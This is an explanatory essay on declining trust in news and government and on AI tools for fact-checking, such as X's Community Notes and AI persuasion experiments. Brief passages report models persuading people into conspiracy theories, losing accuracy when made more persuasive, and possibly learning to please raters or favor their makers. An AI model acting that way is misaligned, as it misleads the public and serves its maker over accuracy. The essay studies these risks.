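Gallup also asks Americans how much they trust the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". About 70 percent said a great deal or a fair amount in the 1970s, compared with just over half around 2000 and 31 percent in 2024 (*Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* and earlier Gallup polls). The figure fell to 28 percent in 2025, then rose to 33 percent. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) shows that nearly all of the rise came from Republicans, whose trust went from 8 to 22 percent in a year. Such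 a fast change probably doesn't reflect an improvement in journalism.

Trust in news is falling in many other countries too. In the Reuters Institute's latest annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, only 37 percent trusted the news. That is the lowest figure in the survey's history, and trust fell in 29 of the 48, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low, according to latest research*. The survey is online, so it largely misses people who don't use the internet.

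Americans have also lost trust in one another. The share who say most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018, and each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before. The share who trust the American people to make judgments under their democratic system dropped from 86 percent in 1976 to 51 percent in 2026. A larger share, 67 percent, still trust their local governments.

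Surveys from 89 democracies show that people have lost trust mainly in elected representatives. Between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliaments fell by about 8 percentage points and trust in governments by about 7, while trust in the civil service rose by about 5 and trust in the police by about 12. A different way of combining the same surveys puts the fall for parliaments at 18 points, so the direction is more certain than the size. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including the United States, France, Brazil and South Korea. It rose in only six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. In most of the others it went up and down without a clear trend.

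### Newspapers and radio

So many things changed over these decades that the trends alone can't show what caused them. To isolate the effect of the media, researchers look for places that got a newspaper, station or network for reasons unrelated to politics, or they pay randomly chosen people to change what they read and watch. Few of these studies measure trust directly. Most measure votes, opinions or participation in local groups, which are related to trust.

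The early history of American newspapers suggests that technology can make media more trustworthy. The share of daily newspapers in American cities that described themselves as independent of a political party rose from 11 percent in 1870 to 62 percent in 1920. Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin, who collected these figures, also found that newspapers became less insulting and more informative about scandals. They argue that cheaper printing and growing cities made it more profitable to inform a large audience than to please a party. Nobody surveyed trust at the time, so we don't know whether readers came to trust newspapers more.

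Newspapers can change how people vote without teaching them much. Shortly before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave randomly chosen households a free subscription to either the more liberal *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times*. People who got the *Post* were 8 percentage points more likely to say they had voted for the Democrat than people who got neither paper. Neither paper measurably changed what readers knew about politics. The sample was small, so the true effect on votes could have been much larger or smaller.

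When a local newspaper closes, lenders seem to trust the local government less. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy compared American counties that lost a newspaper with similar counties nearby that didn't. After a closure, local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their bonds, or $50,000 to $110,000 a year on a debt of $100 million. Gao and colleagues think officials become less efficient when no reporter is watching them. A struggling local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders, and comparing nearby counties only partly accounts for this. Still, the result suggests that reporters who look for wrongdoing can make a government more trustworthy, even if their stories make readers more cynical.

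Radio in interwar Germany had opposite effects depending on who controlled it. Maja Adena and colleagues compared places where reception differed because of their distance from transmitters. From 1929 to 1932, political news on the radio favored the Weimar Republic's government, and the Nazis had almost no access to the airwaves. In those years the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and took control of the radio. By the election on March 5, better reception went with more Nazi votes.

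Later, Nazi radio also helped recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. It worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. Because the study compares places with each other, it can't show how much of the Nazis' 44 percent of the national vote in March 1933 was due to radio. That election also took place amid terror against the other parties. The study does show that radio could reduce support for the Nazis before they controlled it and increase their support five weeks after they took it over.

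Radio can also change what people think their neighbors believe. In Rwanda, ten years after the genocide, Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some communities listen for a year to a soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation program did little to change listeners' own beliefs, but it changed their view of what was normal in their community, including whether people should trust one another. The study included only about a dozen communities, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on listeners' own beliefs.

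Eric Arias tested why this happens with a radio soap opera about violence against women in an indigenous community in Mexico. Some residents heard it privately on a CD, while others heard it in public, through loudspeakers or at a meeting. Attitudes changed only among those who heard it in public and knew their neighbors were hearing it too. This fits the theory of common knowledge and suggests that a broadcaster can help people coordinate in ways that a private news feed can't, even one with the same facts.

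### Television

Television can weaken social ties just by taking up time. Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block some television signals but not others. For each additional channel villagers could receive, they spent about 14 more minutes a day watching television or listening to the radio, and the village had about 7 percent fewer social groups. Villagers with better reception also reported trusting others less.

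Mountains can also isolate a village in other ways, so Olken adjusted for elevation and similar features. He then checked whether the fall in trust and participation had led to worse government, and found no effect on discussion at village meetings or on corruption in a road-building project.

American research on television has concentrated on partisan news. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used the gradual spread of Fox News to estimate its effect on voting. The conservative cable channel started in October 1996 and was available in about 20 percent of American towns by 2000. Between those two years, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in similar towns without it. They estimated that the channel persuaded 3 to 28 percent of its viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican. The range is wide because nobody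 knew exactly how many people were watching.

Cable companies might have added Fox first in towns that were already moving to the right. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu avoided this problem by using channel numbers, which differ from place to place for mostly historical reasons. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, because they come across it sooner. When a lower channel number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model to estimate that, without Fox, the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than 6 points lower in 2008. The 2008 estimate depends heavily on assumptions, because nobody can observe how that election would have gone without Fox.

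In an experiment in September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid some regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN, a rival channel, for up to seven hours a week, and measured both their beliefs and their trust. After a month, these viewers knew more about matters that CNN had covered and Fox had largely left out, such as the long-term effects of Covid. They also became more likely to think that Fox would hide it if President Trump did something wrong. This loss of trust looks like an improvement in judgment, because it came from seeing what Fox had omitted. Most of the effects disappeared within two months, after the payments stopped and the viewers went back to Fox.

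Even accurate television can lower trust by its tone. Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves hired actors to play two candidates for Congress in a televised debate and filmed it twice. The candidates made the same arguments each time, but in one version they were polite and in the other they interrupted, sighed and rolled their eyes. People who watched the rude version trusted politicians and Congress less. They also found it more entertaining, which gives broadcasters a reason to show more of it. The study measured trust immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether years of such television have a lasting effect.

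### The internet

The broadest study of the internet and trust, by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, combined maps of 3G mobile coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. The researchers compared changes within regions that got 3G earlier and later. When a region went from no coverage to full coverage, confidence in the national government fell by roughly 6 percentage points. Mobile networks often reach richer areas first, so the researchers adjusted for income. They also found similar results when they used the frequency of lightning to predict where coverage would spread slowly, since lightning makes networks more expensive to maintain.

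The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and was stronger where it did censor newspapers and television. 3G also made people's views of corruption respond more to real events. In 2016, a leak of documents called the Panama Papers exposed the offshore dealings of many politicians. In the countries concerned, people who lived in regions with 3G then became more likely to see their government as corrupt.

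But as 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes to populists, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning who was corrupt, one might expect honest mainstream rivals to benefit too. Populists may have been better at using social media, or voters may have concluded that all established parties were equally bad.

Giving people access to information doesn't always change what they know or believe. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software for getting around China's censorship, but about half never used it, and access alone had almost no effect. Students who also got a temporary incentive to read foreign news kept reading it after the incentive ended, learned about events that the government had censored, and came to trust the government less. The students came from elite universities, so other people might have reacted differently.

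Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. Those who stayed off knew about 0.19 standard deviations less about the news, but their political opinions became about 0.16 standard deviations less polarized. (By a similar measure, polarization in the United States had risen by about 0.38 standard deviations between 1996 and 2016.) They were also slightly happier, but their dislike of the other party didn't clearly fall.

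A larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and many colleagues, some of them employees of Facebook's parent company, Meta, paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. About 35,000 people took part, including the comparison groups. Leaving had little or no effect on polarization or on whether people thought the election was legitimate. The finding on legitimacy is the closest of these results to a direct measure of institutional trust, but the experiment covered only the last few weeks of the campaign, when most people had already made up their minds.

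Leaving Facebook can even worsen attitudes toward other ethnic groups. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues had some users deactivate their accounts during a week of commemorations of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, mainly if they seldom met members of those groups where they lived. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they encountered them.

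None of these experiments can show what society would be like without Facebook, because a person who leaves it still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who use it. The experiments also change how much time people spend on a platform, not what they see there.

Two experiments published in 2025 changed what people saw instead. Sacha Altay, Emma Hoes and Magdalena Wojcieszak asked people in France and Germany to follow news organizations on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. They became better informed, better at telling true news from false, and more trusting of the news. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the posts that about 1,250 users of X saw during the 2024 American campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and a browser extension moved them down for some users and up for others. Over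 ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts came to feel about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more came to feel about 2 points colder. The changes were small, and neither experiment shows how long they would last.

In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy, most of which reported correlations, not causal effects. Digital media was generally associated with more political participation and more exposure to news, but also with lower political trust, more polarization and more support for populists. The benefits were more common in autocracies and new democracies, and the harms in established democracies. The researchers mainly counted how many studies found effects in each direction, so their review doesn't show how large the effects are. They also treated lower political trust as a harm,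 whether or not the government deserved to be trusted.

### Other explanations for the decline

Governments may have lost trust because they performed badly. This fits the fall in trust during Vietnam and Watergate, and a similar explanation fits banks even better. Americans' confidence in banks fell from 41 to 22 percent between 2007 and 2009, as the financial system nearly collapsed, and it has never fully recovered. Yann Algan and colleagues found that across Europe, trust in national parliaments fell most in the regions where unemployment rose most after the crisis. Hard times can also reduce trust in other people. Maxim Ananyev and Sergei Guriev estimated that in Russia's 2009 recession, a 10 percent fall in income lowered the share of people who trusted others by about 5 percentage points.

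Trust doesn't always follow performance, though. In October 2001, just after the government had failed to prevent the September 11 attacks, Gallup found trust in Washington 18 points higher than in July 2000. People's views of performance also depend partly on which party they support. In 2026, 43 percent of Americans said the federal government was effective at improving people's lives, down from 51 percent a year earlier (Chalfant 2026, *Fewer say US federal government improves their lives, poll finds*). The drop may reflect worse performance, but people who have lost trust in a government for other reasons will also tend to rate its work poorly.

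Party loyalty explains many of the short-term changes. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Public trust in government shifts depending on which party holds power* reports that overall trust in government hardly moved between Gallup's 2024 and 2025 surveys, but Republicans' confidence in the executive branch rose by 83 percentage points after their party won the presidency. In Bell's figures, the two parties' changes didn't cancel out. Between May 2024 and September 2025, trust in Washington fell from 35 to 9 percent among Democrats but rose only from 11 to 26 percent among Republicans. If the two groups are the same size, their average trust falls from 23 to 17.5 percent, which is close to the actual overall fall from 22 to 17 percent.

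Polarization can't explain most of the long decline in trust in government. In 1964, under a Democratic president, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans trusted the government. In 2025, under a Republican president, 9 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans did. Trust therefore fell by 54 points among supporters of the president's party, almost as much as the 64-point fall among supporters of the other party. People who distrust a government led by their own party probably have reasons beyond dislike of the opposition.

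Unequal societies tend to have less trust, and three of the six democracies where trust in parliament rose are Nordic countries with fairly equal incomes. Valgarðsson argues in *Can political trust be rebuilt?* that greater equality is the foundation for rebuilding trust, along with more influence for citizens through bodies such as randomly selected assemblies. But the timing in the United States doesn't fit this pattern well. Trust was falling fast in the late 1960s, when income inequality was near its lowest point since the Second World War, and it partly recovered in the 1980s as inequality grew. Silver and colleagues list inequality, polarization, the internet and changes in the news among the possible reasons Americans trust each other less, but say they can't show that any of them is a cause.

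Timing also limits how much we can blame newer media. Americans' trust in the federal government fell by 60 percentage points between 1964 and 2025, and 41 of those points were lost by 1974, more than two decades before Fox News launched. Television might have contributed to that early fall, because nearly all American homes had a set by then and people could watch coverage of the Vietnam War. But Americans' trust in the media stayed high throughout, at 72 percent in 1976, so they seem to have believed the journalists who told them that the government had lied.

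The internet can't be enough to destroy trust by itself either, since trust survived in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which adopted it early and enthusiastically. A 6-point drop caused by mobile internet would still matter in politics, but it is only a tenth of the American decline, most of which came before mobile internet. Most plausibly, governments' failures started the decline, and media affected how many people heard about the failures, how they interpreted them and whom they blamed. If so, the two causes worked together, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the decline each one explains.

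### When losing trust is an improvement

Most trust surveys record how much people trust an institution but not whether it deserves it. Suppose a town has equal numbers of honest and corrupt officials, and residents can't tell them apart, so they trust 60 percent of each. In the slow-or-race example, misplaced trust cost a developer 2 and misplaced distrust cost it 1. If the same is true of residents, the table shows how different kinds of news might affect them:

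| What residents hear | Honest officials trusted | Corrupt officials trusted | Average trust | Average loss per official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Accurate reports of corruption | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Claims that all officials are crooks | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.7 |
| False accusations against honest officials | 20% | 60% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Flattering propaganda | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.95 |

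A poll of average trust would show the same fall, from 60 to 40 percent, after accurate reporting, general cynicism or a smear campaign. But accurate reporting halves the residents' losses, while the smears increase them. Propaganda produces by far the most trust and almost the largest losses. The numbers are invented, and if fewer officials were corrupt, general cynicism would do more harm than hearing nothing. Well-placed trust is what matters to residents in every case, and it depends on the difference between the second and third columns.

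Studies can sometimes measure that difference. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing the finances of towns chosen by public lottery and publishing the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Among mayors with two recorded violations, early publication reduced the chance of reelection by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 where a local radio station could spread the news. Local radio helped mayors whose audits found no corruption. The researchers could measure these effects without deciding for themselves which mayors deserved support.

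It is usually much harder to tell whether a fall in trust is justified. The study of 3G shows accurate information lowering trust in corrupt governments, but the same phones also carried rumors and propaganda, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the 6-point fall each caused. The same problem arises in the United States, where 89 percent of Americans thought in September 2026 that corruption in government was widespread, 10 points more than a year before, according to Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026). Among Democrats, the figure had risen from 76 to 91 percent. They may have been reacting to real misconduct, to the party in power or to both, and the poll doesn't show which.

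High trust can be a warning sign too. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, trust in parliament has risen only in countries that are not democracies: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Uzbekistan. Some people there may be afraid to tell a pollster what they think. Others may sincerely trust a parliament whose failings they never hear about, the way many of the students in Beijing trusted their government until they read foreign news.

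Suppose an AI company released an assistant that raised public confidence in large technology companies from 20 to 60 percent. If the companies were keeping their safety promises, that could help the public accept a sensible agreement. If they were ignoring their own staff's warnings, as the *New York Times* reported of OpenAI, the assistant would make it easier for them to continue. A survey would show the same rise in trust in both cases. To judge the assistant, someone would need independent evidence of which companies had kept their promises, and would then have to check whether its users trusted those companies more and the others less.

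## AI tools for judging what to believe in public

When people read that an AI company has broken a safety promise, or that a proposed law would cripple the industry, few can check whether it's true. AI tools could help by attaching corrections to misleading posts, keeping records of who has been reliable, or talking people through the evidence. The best-studied system of this kind is Community Notes on the social network X, which shows a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it's helpful.

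### How Community Notes selects notes

In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or unhelpful. When Twitter, as X was then called, started a small pilot in January 2021, a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful". A simple count like that lets a large or well-organized group get any note it likes approved. *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), an interview with the designers, describes how the designers tried several alternatives before settling on bridging.

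The method, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out in full, predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

"Helpful" counts as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0. The algorithm finds the values of leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint that best fit all the ratings so far. It uses no information about anyone's politics, but the viewpoints it finds match left and right fairly closely. The viewpoint term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions, so it accounts for the approval that a note gets merely from its own side. X uses only the note's helpfulness score to decide whether to show it, and in 2022 that score had to be at least 0.40.

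Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Ninety left-leaning and ten right-leaning people rate two notes:

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% | −0.4 | 0.1 |
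| Note 2 | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |

X would show Note 2 and not Note 1, even though Note 1 would win a simple vote, because Note 2 has the higher helpfulness. Note 1's ratings fit the formula only if its helpfulness is 0.1, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1 for the left and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the right. Note 2's helpfulness is 0.4, which gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for both sides.

The real algorithm also penalizes large values, and in 2022 its penalty was five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and a note with few ratings rarely gets a high score. A second round of scoring excludes raters whose earlier ratings often differed from the final result.

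Bridging selects for agreement rather than truth, but Baxter argues that the two go together because people who usually disagree seldom approve the same false correction. Matthew Allen and colleagues found some support for this in 2024, when they judged 97 percent of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines to be entirely accurate. However, X shows nothing when one side rejects a correct note, so the system is better at settling whether a video is two years old than whether an AI company is being reckless. A small number of hostile raters can also keep a good note from appearing, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research.

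### What the notes achieve

In a 2022 experiment, Twitter showed notes on posts to only some users. Those who saw the notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share the posts. In a separate survey experiment, a note made people about 26 percent less likely to agree with a misleading claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found larger effects in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. They compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts whose notes never appeared. Over the following hours, a note cut further reposts by 62 percent on average. Users deleted 17 percent of the posts with visible notes and 10 percent of the others. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, using a different method, estimated a 46 percent fall in reposts.

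Most notes never appear, though, and the rest usually appear late. X showed about 10 percent of the notes in Chuai and Pilarski's data. The median note became visible 18 hours after the post, whereas a post typically got half its reposts in about 6 hours. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict. Some notes also disappear as more ratings come in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happened to 30 percent of the notes shown between late 2022 and mid-2024.

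The four-year review reports that a post has typically reached 80 percent of its audience after 15 hours. By a rough calculation, if a note appears then and cuts the remaining spread by 62 percent, total spread falls by about 12 percent. The review also cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never get a visible one. Averaged over all posts with a proposed note, the reduction is only about 1 percent. This probably explains why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no overall drop in engagement, even though individual notes reduce the spread of the posts they appear on.

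### Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025. Volunteers still rate the notes, which X labels as AI-written. The most productive program belongs to SpaceXAI, which runs X and develops the Grok models. It works through posts that users have flagged, starting with those most likely to end up with a visible note. Two versions of Grok research each post and draft notes, other models reject weak drafts, and the program deletes a submitted note if early ratings suggest that it will fail.

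In June 2026, one AI program wrote 41 percent of all notes proposed for X's Community Notes and 52 percent of those X showed, while using only 22 percent of volunteers' ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the program's developers, reports these figures. Since X admitted AI writers, the number of notes it shows each day has risen by 86 percent. The AI notes mostly add to what people do. Among posts with a visible note, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human ones.

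In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) independently tested the quality of AI-written notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The gap was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The AI cited more reliable sources on average. Its main fault was taking jokes and opinions literally, so raters more often said its notes weren't needed. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

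Combining people and AI has worked less well so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1 percent of AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. A typical collaborative note had only five raters. About 5 percent of the suggestions were objections to using AI at all.

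AI has made notes easier to write, but people still have to rate them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submitted notes rose by 59 percent and ratings per note fell by 35 percent. Reusing notes that volunteers have already approved is one way to save effort. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky, a rival network. Their program for finding such repeats attached a suitable note 73 percent of the time, which is not accurate enough for a system that attaches corrections to people's posts automatically.

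The growth of AI notes also makes it more important to know whether they are accurate and treat AI companies evenly, which ratings can't show. An AI that learns from past ratings may become better at pleasing raters without becoming more accurate, so someone has to check its accuracy separately. SpaceXAI competes with the other frontier AI companies. Its program's code is public and its notes go through the same vote as everyone else's, but these studies did not test whether its notes treat SpaceXAI and its rivals alike. In May the news site Indicator objected that a project meant to empower ordinary users was now in the hands of a few bot operators.

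### Forethought's proposals

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) imagine five tools that would go well beyond X:

- **Context notes everywhere.** A browser would show notes like those on X beside misleading content on any website.
- **Rhetoric flags.** An AI would underline loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support the claim, with a one-line explanation of each. Writers could use it on their own drafts.
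- **Track records.** An AI would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into facts, predictions and promises, and score how often each kind held up.
- **Tests of AI honesty.** Published rankings would show which AI systems flatter users, favor their makers or sound more certain than they should. One test would swap the names of two companies in otherwise identical questions and check whether the answer changes.
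- **Claim tracing.** Clicking on a claim would show where it came from, through each citation back to the original data.

Forethought's rough cost estimates vary widely. If handling a short post takes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI models process), a good model would cost 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Flagging rhetoric would cost more. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences per page, reads 600 sentences. Five AI calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens per call, would use 3 million tokens and cost from $1 to hundreds of dollars per hour of reading. Assessing one person's track record would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, but everyone could then use the result.

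The estimate for context notes may be too high for claims that recur. At 1 to 10 cents per post, processing a million posts would cost $10,000 to $100,000. Arora and colleagues' program cost about $151 per million posts because cheap filters discarded 99 percent of them before the expensive model judged any. However, the program could only reuse existing notes and could not research new claims.

Forethought also suggests that an AI could predict which notes readers will find helpful, so that notes could appear before anyone rates them. That would remove much of the delay, but results from X suggest that such predictions aren't good enough yet. SpaceXAI's program already tries to submit only notes that volunteers will approve, but its notes become visible on only about 8 to 10 percent of the posts from X's feeds that it submits notes for. Some of the notes that don't appear may be good ones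 that too few people rated.

In Forethought's view, the social obstacles are bigger than the technical ones. Most people won't seek out such tools, so platforms or browsers would have to build them in, or experts would have to use them on the public's behalf, much as forecasters use weather satellites. People with poor track records would attack the ratings, some would sue, and they might set up rival tools. Public figures could also improve their scores by deleting old statements or saying only obvious things. Forethought's main remedy is to publish the method so that anyone can check a rating, but people who distrust the organization behind the ratings may not bother to check.

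The largest benefit Forethought hopes for is that people will lie less once they expect to be caught, but the best evidence from X is discouraging. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. On average, accounts whose posts received a visible note went on to post as much misleading material as similar accounts whose posts had notes that were never shown. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand posted 10 percent more afterward.

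Politicians and chief executives may have more to lose. In 2012 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen US state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers were watching and that a bad rating could hurt them. Those legislators were less likely to have the accuracy of their statements questioned during the campaign. Few legislators in either group were challenged, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two studies are compatible, because exposure, like inspection, deters only people who expect it to hurt them, and people whose accounts gain followers from outrage may expect it to help them.

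### Talking people out of beliefs, and into them

An AI can also respond to a person's own reasons for believing something, which a note can't. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while others discussed an unrelated topic. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

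This result contradicted a common view that conspiracy believers don't respond to evidence. In a follow-up, the AI had little effect when the researchers told it to persuade people without facts. But most participants still believed their theory to some degree afterward. All of them had also agreed to take part in a study, while someone who distrusts AI companies might never start the conversation.

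AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In a study reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues told a model to argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people preferred the AI that promoted the theories. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote a conspiracy.

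Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive by having nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Special training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from about 78 to 62 percent.

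The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. More likely, a model runs out of good evidence when it has to produce a great many claims, and the listener can't check them all. Either way, changing someone's mind doesn't show that the AI was right. An organization should therefore judge a debunking tool by whether people end up closer to the truth, including on questions where their original view was correct, rather than by how many people it persuades.

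### Fake media and doubts about real media

People are poor at spotting fake images, audio and video. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants and found that people classified media correctly only 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. AI-generated media has improved since those studies.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger invented a scandal about the American senator Elizabeth Warren and found that a fake video of it deceived people about as often as audio or text versions did. Fakes may do more harm by making people doubt what is real than by deceiving them. When Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British people a fake video of Barack Obama, it left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

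A politician can exploit such doubts by calling a true story fake, and the benefit gained is known as the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support if people had read about it, but not if they had seen it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

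Companies can use this defense too. In 2023 the family of a man who died in a Tesla cited a 2016 recording of Elon Musk praising the safety of the car's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers said they could not vouch for the recording because Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about what he had said. Voters can't question a witness under oath as a court can, so if an AI executive denied having made a promise on video, the public would need another way to check.

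Claim tracing could help people judge whether a recording is authentic. Some cameras and editing programs already attach a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. A valid signature is good evidence that a recording is authentic, but a missing one is little evidence that it is fake, because most genuine recordings are unsigned. A tool that treated every unsigned video as suspect would add to the liar's dividend by making it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

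### Will people accept corrections from an AI?

Americans are wary of AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried. In another Pew survey that August, only 9 percent said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Americans also have low confidence in large technology companies, which is a further problem because those companies make most of the tools.

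People's responses to particular corrections are more encouraging. Esther Boissin and colleagues repeated the conspiracy conversations but told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to a person or an AI. But Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people in the United States and Britain thought headlines were less accurate if they were labeled as written by AI, whether the headlines were true or false. The label may matter more for headlines because readers have almost nothing to judge except the source, without the reasons that a three-round conversation provides.

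Partisan differences over AI fact-checking seem to depend on the brand. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) studied more than a million requests in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Republicans were more likely to use Grok, and Democrats to use Perplexity. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both systems made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when the researchers told participants which system had checked the post, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

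On X, AI notes had only a small advantage among right-leaning raters, which suggests another partisan gap, although the right was already less enthusiastic about notes written by people. In the 2022 survey, nearly 80 percent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

So a correction from Grok about SpaceXAI, or from Claude about Anthropic, might persuade few of the people who most need convincing. As with shared forecasts, publishing answers from several rival companies' systems together would help, especially if a system sometimes corrected claims that favored its own maker.

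### From better information to better AI governance

Forethought links these tools to AI governance by arguing that many people with a stake in AI want the public to expect a particular future, and that track records would help people tell good forecasters from persuasive speakers. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

AI tools for checking public claims could lead to better AI rules. In 2024 California debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive AI models. Some opponents said it could send developers to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill's perjury clause applied only to people who knowingly lied to the government. A context note quoting the clause could have settled that point within minutes. But it might not have saved the bill, because Governor Gavin Newsom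 vetoed it even after legislators removed the clause. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. Corrections can clear up what a law says, but much of the argument over AI laws is about priorities and uncertain predictions.

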